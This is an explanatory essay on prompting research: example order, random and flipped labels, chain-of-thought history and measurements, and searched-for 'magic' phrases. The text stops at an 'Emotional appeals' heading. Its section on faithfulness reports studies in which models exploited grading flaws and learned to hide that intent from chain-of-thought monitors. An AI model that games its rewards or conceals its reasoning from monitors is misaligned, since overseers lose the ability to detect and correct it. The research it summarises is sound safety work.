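Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find good orders without any new solved examples. They had the model write its own test inputs, tried each order on them, and favoured the orders that produced the most even mix of labels. They measured evenness by entropy,

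−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers that receive each label. With two labels, entropy is zero if all the answers are the same and highest if they split evenly. Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms, for example from 60% to about 68%. It gets around part of the difficulty that Perez and colleagues had described, since a user with only a handful of examples can still screen out the worst prompts. But the method would probably mislead someone whose real inputs nearly all belonged to one category.

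Newer models still have this problem. *Order Matters* (2025) again reports that good examples can fail if they are in the wrong order, and that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere.

### Do the answers have to be right?

If a model learns a task from examples, wrong answers in the examples should ruin its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the labels in their prompts with random ones, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They used 16 examples per prompt, 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, and six language models, including the base version of GPT-3. They tested the largest models on only six of the sets because of the cost.

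Random labels lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels generally still did much better than prompts with no examples.

To find out what the examples were contributing, Min and colleagues changed other parts of them:

- When they replaced the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points.
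- When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the usual method, in which the model predicts the label from the text.
- When they removed the inputs or the labels, so that the prompt no longer consisted of pairs, the examples became about as useful as no examples, or worse.

The examples showed the model what sort of text it would be given, which answers it could give and how to format them. A few examples were enough for this, and adding more than eight made little difference. The model had already learned what makes a review positive during training.

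Min and colleagues noted that this agreed with Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location, but they rejected the further claim that examples are unnecessary. They considered examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do, which seems right for most users. Reynolds and McDonell found a colon prompt that worked for translation, but someone with a more unusual task may not know which words will identify it.

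This result is easy to exaggerate. The scores are averages, and on one set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered the score of a model called GPT-J by nearly 14 points. Some random labels are also correct by chance, about half of them when there are two possible labels. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no examples. They also tested only tasks in which the model chose from a list of answers. Most of these tasks were familiar ones, such as judging sentiment, which a model may already be able to do without relying much on the examples.

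### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task location a mathematical form. They assumed that every document has a hidden "concept" that shapes what comes next. In short biographies, for instance, a person's nationality usually follows their name. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with, and it can do the same with a prompt:

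p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The first term inside the integral is the probability of an output if a particular concept applies. The second is the probability that this concept applies, given the prompt. The integral adds up the product of the two terms over all concepts, so the most likely concepts have the most influence.

In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The next word could begin a nationality or an occupation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts by giving nationality a probability of 10% and occupation 90%, and that each example is five times as likely under nationality. The odds on nationality start at 1 to 9. They rise to 5 to 9 after one example, 25 to 9 after two and 125 to 9 after three, which correspond to probabilities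 of about 36%, 74% and 93%. This shows why a few examples may be enough. Once the probability of the right concept is close to 100%, another example can raise it only slightly.

But a prompt jumps between examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. A real biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's predictions still become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that the information in each example must outweigh the confusion caused by these jumps. Both the inputs and the answers provide information, which is consistent with the small effect of random labels.

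They then trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models could use examples of those concepts, and did better with more and longer examples. In one version, the models did worse with a few examples than with none, then did better again with many. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unnatural structure of the prompt had distracted the models. Reynolds and McDonell's scores on Curie had fallen and recovered in the same way.

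The examples did not help when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training, as task location predicts, because the model had nothing to locate. But Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some new tasks by combining operations it already knows, such as copying and reordering. A small model that has seen only five concepts knows far fewer of these operations than a large model does.

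Real language models may not follow the formula closely. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes an objection based on the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian forecaster who thinks the order of the data is irrelevant shouldn't expect their forecast to drift in a known direction as more data arrives. If they expected it to rise, they should raise it now. Researchers found that language models violate this rule, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The formula can still be a useful approximation, but the theory is unfinished. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues, still lists in-context learning among the behaviours that are hard to explain with a single theory.

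### Learning a new rule

Researchers can test whether a model learns from a prompt only if it can't already recognise the task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, regardless of how they are paired. Task learning means learning a new rule from the pairs. To isolate task learning, the researchers removed any description of the task and replaced the labels with symbols that had no clear meaning. They also reassigned the symbols for each prompt, so a model could work out which one stood for "positive" only from the pairs.

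*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes an even harder test, in which the examples contradicted what the models had learned in training. The researchers consistently flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive", and tested several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models still went by the ordinary meaning of the words, as task location would predict. Large models could follow the flipped labels instead. A model that had only located the familiar task of judging reviews would not have reversed its answers, so the large models must have learned something from the pairing of reviews and labels.

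This is compatible with the results from Min and colleagues. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model loses little by relying on what it has already learned, whereas flipped labels follow a consistent rule. The ability to learn from unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in larger models.

Training a model to follow instructions strengthened both its ability to learn what labels mean from examples and its reliance on their ordinary meanings, but it strengthened the reliance on ordinary meanings more. An assistant may therefore understand a request quickly but fail to follow examples that use familiar words in an unfamiliar way. A user who wants an unusual classification might do better to invent new labels than to redefine old ones.

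Knowledge from training still interferes even when a model uses the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse. It also changed how evenly the models spread their probabilities across the answers. A model that ignored the labels would have made the same predictions either way.

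The number of examples matters too, and later models have room for far more of them than GPT-3 did. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes tests of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both accept images as well as text. On nine of ten data sets, each doubling of the number of examples improved Gemini's performance by about the same amount. GPT-4o also improved on most of the data sets, but less steadily. In the tests by Min and colleagues, the gains had nearly stopped after eight examples. If the examples had only helped Gemini identify the task, its performance would probably have stopped improving early as well.

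Both accounts of few-shot prompting were partly right. A handful of examples of a familiar task mostly helps the model recognise it, and small models may do little else with them. Larger models can also learn a new rule from the prompt, and more examples give them more to learn from. Brown and colleagues described roughly this range in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell were right about translation, and that a poor zero-shot score often means the model misunderstood the request, but task location doesn't explain how a model can follow flipped labels.

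Researchers have since looked for the two abilities inside the models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during training, and that models in which they competed more strongly were worse at using examples.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the abilities to different attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One group of heads steers the prediction towards the set of possible labels, and another moves it towards the correct one among them. When the researchers disabled the first group, the model could no longer recognise the task, while disabling the second mainly made it less accurate. Recognition was crucial when the model chose from fixed labels, but learning mattered more in open-ended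 writing. The experiments with random labels had used only questions with a fixed choice of answers, which depend mainly on recognition.

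## Asking the model to work step by step

Solved examples could show GPT-3 what form an answer should take, but it often got the answer wrong when a problem needed several steps. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon found that GPT-3 could solve some of these problems if it wrote out its working before the answer. Researchers later named this working a chain of thought. Companies now train models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought without being prompted to.

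### The first transcripts

OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication. According to Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), users of the API and AI Dungeon discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 could solve such problems when they had a fictional character work through them step by step in conversation. Some players posted their sessions on the video games board of 4chan, an anonymous discussion site, and Branwen's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* has three entries for these posts. One features Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series, and another features Lilly, from the visual novel Katawa Shoujo.

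The directory also lists two posts KaryoKleptid made on Twitter on 17 July. Reynolds and McDonell described dialogues by KaryoKleptid in which GPT-3 followed set procedures, such as finding an answer by brute force (trying each possibility in turn and checking it).

Robertson's dialogue from the same summer is the easiest to examine because *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* includes the mistakes. Robertson asked how to add up a list recursively, that is, by repeating one small operation on what is left of the list. GPT-3's first plan began by taking an item from an empty list. When Robertson asked how anyone could do that, GPT-3 wrote that the program would crash and then gave a different method.

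Robertson ended up running two sessions, one to remove the first number from the list and the other to add that number to a running total. Given the list 9, 3, 4, 5, they reached the correct total of 21. Twice the output contained no answer, and Robertson had to regenerate it.

GPT-3 made mistakes with larger numbers. When asked to add 38 to 455, it answered 483 instead of 493 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. After a correction, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, but then gave 1,241 for 115 + 23 by carrying a 1 that didn't exist. Robertson said it had almost learned to carry and then overfitted, meaning that it applied the lesson where it didn't belong.

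Robertson did a good deal of the work here, deciding how to divide the problem, spotting the errors and passing results from one session to the other. One reader predicted that people would most often share the examples in which the human contribution was hardest to see. The transcript is good evidence that GPT-3 could carry out small steps, but much weaker evidence that it could plan them.

### Why writing might help

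Gwern Branwen turned the players' trick into general advice for problems GPT-3 fails at, which was to try rewriting them as a multi-step process or an "inner monologue". Branwen argued that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem may need more steps in sequence than that allows, even if GPT-3 could manage each step separately.

GPT-3 processes text through a stack of 96 layers. At each layer, the calculation for one token can use what lower layers have computed about earlier tokens, but nothing can travel back down the stack. If the next token has to be the answer, the number of layers limits how many steps GPT-3 can do in sequence, however hard the question is. But GPT-3 can use the text as working memory by writing down an intermediate result, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. The next token gets another pass through the 96 layers, which can start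 from that result instead of having to work it out.

Parity, the task on which Branwen had seen GPT-3 split its probabilities evenly, shows the difference. To find whether 1011 contains an odd or even number of ones, a person can keep a tally digit by digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each word depends only on the word before it and the next digit. Without the tally, the model has to combine all the digits in a single pass.

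Branwen also offered a toy model of the gain. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, independently of the others, then

chance of a correct answer = Pⁿ.

If a model gets each step right with probability P, independently of the others, it gets all five steps of a problem right with probability P⁵. That is 59% when P is 0.90 and 95% when P is 0.99, so a modest rise in P has a large effect on the final answer. Writing out the steps raises P by replacing one vague, difficult task with several clear, easy ones. The formula also suggests why small models gain little from the method. They err so often on each step that a long chain nearly always contains a mistake.

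In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a version of the working-memory argument in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer, the kind of network GPT-3 is, can solve only a limited class of highly parallel problems if it must answer at once. If it may write a number of steps proportional to the input's length, it can also follow any procedure that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as keeping a tally. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial of that length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights, and don't guarantee that training will find them.

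The theory doesn't explain why a model that predicts text well has to be asked to work step by step, if doing so makes its predictions more accurate. Branwen suggested that this is because people rarely write out all their working. On most web pages the answer directly follows the question, so a base model also guesses an answer immediately instead of working it out.

### From a conversation to a phrase

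Robertson and KaryoKleptid had guided GPT-3 by hand, which nobody could do for a test with thousands of questions. In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell argued that such guidance was often unnecessary, because GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems and a prompt only had to signal that the text should contain one. They suggested openings such as "For a problem like this," and "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

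They illustrated the second phrase with a short problem: if f(x) = x*x, what is f(f(3))? The correct answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 9 × 9. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 wrote:

f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27

GPT-3 multiplied 9 by 3 when it should have squared it, and got 27. On the next line it correctly stated that f(3) is 9, but then gave 27 again. Reynolds and McDonell printed this output to demonstrate the prompt, which had succeeded in getting GPT-3 to write steps, but they did not mention the error.

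The other example was a multiple-choice question from the SAT, the American college entrance test, which asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". Given the same phrase, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan for answering analogy questions but gave no answer. A stricter prompt, which began with definitions of "fledgling" and "experience", made it discuss the options one at a time.

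Reynolds and McDonell had foreseen that a model writing freely may wander off the task, or may never state its answer in a form that a program can find. They interrupted the model with the words "Thus, the correct answer is". After each token, they had GPT-3 calculate how likely those words were to come next, and they inserted them when the probability peaked.

Reynolds and McDonell also thought that existing tests underestimated GPT-3 by requiring its first token to be the answer. They suspected that this was part of why GPT-3 had barely beaten random guessing on some sections of a large multiple-choice exam now known as MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics. But they published no accuracy figures for any of their step-by-step prompts.

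### Measuring the effect

Writing out the steps did not always help in early tests. In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that models did worse when they had to write a solution before the answer. Most of these models were versions of GPT-2, far smaller than GPT-3.

The first large gains came from fine-tuned models. In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with written solutions. They fine-tuned one copy of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the full solutions and another on the final answers alone. A month later Maxwell Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Show Your Work*. They taught models to do tasks such as long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what a Python program would do by writing intermediate results in a "scratchpad"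 before answering. They tried both fine-tuning and putting a few examples in the prompt.

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that fine-tuning was unnecessary if the model was large enough. Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the method its usual name. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote a few sentences of working before each answer. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working is that two cans hold six balls, and five plus six is eleven. For comparison, they also used a prompt with the same eight problems and only the answers.

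Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, dropped the examples in May 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then sent the whole text back to the model with a phrase like "Therefore, the answer is" at the end, much as Reynolds and McDonell had done. They tested the method on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems.

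| Researchers | Task | Method | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GSM8K | Fine-tuning | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| Nye and colleagues | Polynomials | Few-shot prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues | Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Wei and colleagues, using PaLM | GSM8K | Few-shot prompt | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues, using GPT-3 | GSM8K | Zero-shot prompt | 10.4% | 40.7% |
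| Kojima and colleagues, using GPT-3 | MultiArith | Zero-shot prompt | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The rows come from different models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns of each row. Wei and colleagues found that the gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than they did without the steps. This agrees with Branwen's toy model and may explain why the MATH result was the opposite.

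Kojima and colleagues also scored alternative phrases on MultiArith, including the one from the 2021 paper. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" reached 72.2%, against 78.7% for "Let's think step by step" and 17.7% for the bare question. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Reynolds and McDonell's phrase therefore captured most of the gain, more than a year before anyone published a measurement of it. The comparison isn't quite a test of what they had seen, because Kojima and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. (Other researchers have since had programs search for higher-scoring phrases.)

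Wei and colleagues ran controls to find out why the steps helped. They used LaMDA, an earlier Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. In one control, a row of dots replaced the working in the examples, so the model produced extra tokens that contained no information. It scored 6.4%. Another control put the working after the answer, to test whether the working helped only by making relevant knowledge easier to retrieve. The model then scored 6.1%.

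The second control supports the practitioners' view that the steps have to come before the answer. The dots refine their mechanism by suggesting that extra tokens, which give a model more passes through its layers, helped LaMDA only when they recorded something that later passes could use. Models can learn to use blank tokens, however. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes 2024 work from New York University in which models used strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought, but those models, unlike LaMDA, had been specially trained on the task.

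### The dispute over credit

Popular accounts usually credit Google with the technique. IEEE Spectrum wrote that a Google team introduced it in 2023, a year after the paper by Wei and colleagues appeared. Labourdette, in *The machine that writes to itself*, calls "Let's think step by step" the discovery of 2022. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, challenged this version in April 2026 with an article that Branwen's directory lists as *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

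Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the article, says the AI Dungeon players were among the first people to see a model use a chain of thought. Branwen had taken a similar view for years, writing that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then several academic teams had "rediscovered" the method. The summary adds that Robertson, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, remembered little about the post and had no interest in fame.

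The dates support Reisner's account of who first noticed the effect. The players' transcripts are from July 2020, and Wei and colleagues published their paper 18 months later. By then Branwen had explained the effect, and Reynolds and McDonell had found a general phrase that produced it, so Google did not introduce the idea.

A transcript can show that something happened once, but not how often it happens or what caused it. The players chose which sessions to post. They could regenerate a bad reply, and their questions may have steered the character towards the answer. They also used a modified GPT-3 with an unknown amount of hidden text in the prompt. To measure the effect, someone had to choose the prompt in advance, ask the same questions with and without steps, and count every failure. Cobbe, Nye, Wei, Kojima and their colleagues did this, and they found things the players couldn't have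 learned from transcripts, including that the method makes small models perform worse and that the steps have no effect if they come after the answer.

Some hobbyists measured their results. Branwen's directory includes a 2020 item by Brockman whose title reports a score of 69% on Word in Context, the vocabulary test on which GPT-3 had done worse than chance in OpenAI's paper. But without a matching score for the same prompt minus the reasoning, this one result doesn't show how much the reasoning added.

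Saying that the players "invented" the method also overlooks earlier research. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford trained a model to write out a rationale for algebra problems before choosing an answer. The players deserve credit for the new finding in 2020 that a general-purpose model could do something similar when prompted, without being trained for it. Whether this influenced Google's researchers is a separate question, and Branwen's word "rediscovered" implies that the later teams came to it independently. The clearest link between the players and later research is Reynolds and McDonell, who credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid, and whose phrase Kojima and colleagues tested.

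Lara Translate's summary also attributes the effect to the context that written steps add, which steers the model towards a more precise answer. This is true, since a model does condition on everything it has written, but it leaves out the limit on computation. Without that limit, it is hard to see why a model should need to write down something it could have worked out silently.

### Where it still helps

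By 2024 "think step by step" had become standard advice for every kind of question. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Zayne Sprague and colleagues examined where it helped. They collected results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions. In the published results, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a sequence of coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

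Their analysis of MMLU bears on what Reynolds and McDonell had suspected about that exam. As much as 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. On the rest, answering immediately was about as accurate. Forcing an immediate answer had held models back in mathematics, as the 2021 paper's argument implied, but it made little difference to questions about law or history. Those mostly require the model to recall a fact, and room to calculate doesn't make that easier.

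Working step by step can also make a model perform worse. In *Mind Your Step (By Step)*, also from 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. One was learning to recognise strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored up to 36 percentage points lower on this task than GPT-4o did without reasoning.

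Meanwhile, companies were training models to work step by step without being asked. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model and training method in January 2025. DeepSeek gave a base model problems with checkable answers, let it write at any length, and rewarded it when the final answer was correct. This made chains of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the model began to write longer chains. A version trained this way without any worked examples from people improved from 15.6% to 71.0% accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition.

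Reasoning models already work step by step without being asked. In their second *Prompting Science Report*, published in June 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how much the request still helped. They asked each model 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating every question 25 times under each condition to avoid the early prompters' mistake of relying on a single sample. The request raised the average score of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about 3 points and lowered that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount. It also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer.

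Models without reasoning training gained more on average, up to 13.5 points, compared with a prompt that told them to answer directly. But when Meincke and colleagues didn't specify how to answer, many models wrote out steps anyway, and asking for them added much less. Asking also made some models occasionally get questions wrong that they otherwise got right every time.

Asking a model to work step by step has lost most of its value because models are now trained to do it unasked, but the written steps matter as much as ever. A 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Branwen's directory, is that leading models succeed half the time on problems that take a person about three minutes if they can't write anything before the answer.

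### Whether the steps explain the answer

A written chain of thought looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the chain faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer. Someone checking a model for errors or bad behaviour would like to rely on its chain of thought, but early prompters already had a reason to doubt that such chains were faithful.

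Reynolds and McDonell warned that a prompt must discourage "premature verdicts". They argued that once a model has written an answer, any further steps only rationalise it and can't make it more likely to be right. They recommended phrases such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices", which delay the decision. In their own algebra example, for instance, GPT-3 reached 27 on the first line. On the second, it wrote the correct value of f(3) but then repeated 27, which is inconsistent with that value.

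Delaying the answer until after the reasoning was not enough. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In the biased prompts, the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They reasoned before answering, as the 2021 paper advised, but gave plausible arguments for the biased choice. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported such choices, and only one mentioned the pattern.

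Reasoning models do somewhat better. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, which meant the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

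Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the problems, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is a worse result than the one with hints for anyone who hopes to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning, because exploiting the grading is the kind of behaviour they would be looking for.

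Both experiments used questions that a model could answer without much calculation. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may need the steps to reach the answer, in which case they are more likely to show how it got there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a model's answer depends on its steps. They cut a chain short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some tasks, but on others the model gave the same answer almost regardless of the steps, which suggests that it had settled on the answer in advance.

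Even when a model needs the steps it writes, they may not be the reasoning they appear to be. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory trained models on chains of thought that were incorrect or irrelevant to the problem, and that the models performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct chains sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. These results show that a right answer doesn't prove the steps before it are sound, though the task was narrow and models trained for it may behave differently from a general assistant.

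Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed that it meant to exploit flaws in the tests of its code. The model learned to hide its intent and kept exploiting the flaws. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a later training run at Google that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts discussed in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

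A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss the problem in all three cases. Nothing had pushed Turpin's models to mention the pattern in their examples, but the models at OpenAI and Google had learned to leave out evidence they used to include, because training had penalized mentioning it.

Models may now be starting to do some of this computation without writing it out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". Such a model can run text through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so the amount of computation per token is no longer fixed. That loosens the limit that, according to Branwen, made GPT-3 write out its working.

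## Magic words: praise, threats, tips and politeness

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on school word problems by about 30 points, so people looked for other short phrases that might work as well. By the end of 2023 they were offering chatbots tips, threatening them, and telling them that someone's career was at stake. These are magic words, phrases that people believe will improve an answer even though they add no information about the task.

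### Naming a kind of text, or urging the model on

Some short phrases do carry information. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, Alec Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after a news article to make the model summarise it. The letters stand for "too long; didn't read", and on internet forums a short summary usually follows them, so the phrase made a summary the likely next text. Without it, GPT-2's average score for overlap with a human summary fell by 6.4 points. Even with the phrase, GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

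People who used image generators had a similar trick of ending descriptions with "trending on ArtStation", a reference to a website where professional artists show their work. Image models learn from captioned pictures, so users reasoned that the phrase would steer the model towards the kind of polished pictures captioned that way. Sabeti's "award-winning" short story relied on the same idea. In Xie and colleagues' formula, a phrase that names the task raises the probability of one hidden concept relative to the others.

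Phrases such as "I'll tip you $100" or "my job depends on this" urge the model on without describing the kind of text the user wants. People who use them usually reason as if the model were a worker who has been holding back and will try harder for money or out of fear.

Pleas and offers of tips might work even if the model has no motives. A model trained on human writing may have learned that desperate or generous requests tend to get careful replies. A plea would then make a careful reply more likely, much as "TL;DR:" makes a summary more likely. If the model had motives, a larger tip should help more than a small one, and refusing to tip should make replies worse. If the effect comes from associations in the training text, it could differ between models, and the same phrase could even make some replies worse.

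### Changes that shouldn't matter

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested the assumption that task-naming phrases work because of their meaning. They trained several models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 templates for the question, some instructive, some irrelevant and some misleading. The models often learned just as fast with the irrelevant and misleading templates as with the instructive ones. The words a model had to answer with, such as "yes" and "no", mattered more than the meaning of the rest of the prompt.

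But these models were trained on examples, from which they could learn the task regardless of the template's wording. GPT-2 had no such examples when prompted with "TL;DR:". Webson and Pavlick found mixed evidence when they tested instruction-tuned models without examples. Their result shows that a prompt can work for reasons unrelated to its meaning, but it doesn't show that meaning never matters.

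Layout alone can have a large effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the meaning of few-shot prompts the same and varied only their formatting, such as spacing, capitals and the punctuation between fields. The largest accuracy gap they found between formats was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. How well a format worked with one model only weakly predicted how well it worked with another, so comparing two models with a single prompt may show which model the prompt suits rather than which is better.

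Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested even smaller changes to prompts. They gave ChatGPT 11,000 items to classify, from film reviews to grammar problems, at a temperature of zero. Adding one space to the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, or about one in twenty. But the space spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, so accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% with a space at the beginning and 78.4% with one at the end.

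### Programs that search for phrases

When people can't predict which wording will work, a program can test many. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) showed a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and had it propose instructions that might have produced those outputs. Their program scored each instruction on some solved examples, dropped the worst, tested the rest on more examples and kept the best. On 24 simple language tasks, the chosen instructions did at least as well as ones written by people.

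They then used the method to improve on "Let's think step by step". They collected reasoning that had led the model to correct answers, and searched for an opening, starting with "Let's", that made this reasoning most likely. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and went on to mention being sure of the right answer. With a tuned version of GPT-3, it scored 82.0% on MultiArith, 3.3 points more than the original phrase, and 43.0% on GSM8K, a gain of 2.3 points.

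Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used the results of earlier attempts to guide the search. Their program showed a language model the 20 best phrases so far, listed from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems, and asked for a new phrase that would score higher. It collected eight suggestions at each step, scored them on about 260 training problems from GSM8K and updated the list. The search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which soon became popular prompting advice.

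The researchers scored the phrases on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems using two Google models, the base model PaLM 2-L and the instruction-tuned text-bison.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues' phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% | – |
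| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% | – |
| "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:" | – | 68.5% |

"Take a deep breath" beat "Break this down." by about four problems out of 1,319, far too few to show that mentioning a breath helped. The program also placed the phrase at the start of PaLM 2-L's own answer, so the model was not being told to calm down. It was continuing an answer that began with a promise to work methodically. In this experiment, the best-known urging phrase was therefore closer to one that names the task.

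A phrase's meaning doesn't explain its score very well either. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5% and "Let's think step by step." 71.8%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%, although it combines the two. Zhou and colleagues' phrase beat "Let's think step by step" on GPT-3 and, narrowly, on text-bison, but scored 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. This fits what Sclar and colleagues found about formats, so a phrase found by searching on one model needs retesting on the next.

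The choice of phrase mattered much less for text-bison, whose scores in the table span about 12 points, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L. An instruction-tuned model already tends to answer a question properly without a special opening, though tuning may not be the whole reason for the gap because the two models differ in other ways.

People remained useful even when the search for prompts was automated. *The Prompt Report*, a 2024 survey of prompting techniques, includes a case study that describes language models as "cajoled, not programmed". In that study, an automated search worked best when a person revised its results.

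### Emotional appeals

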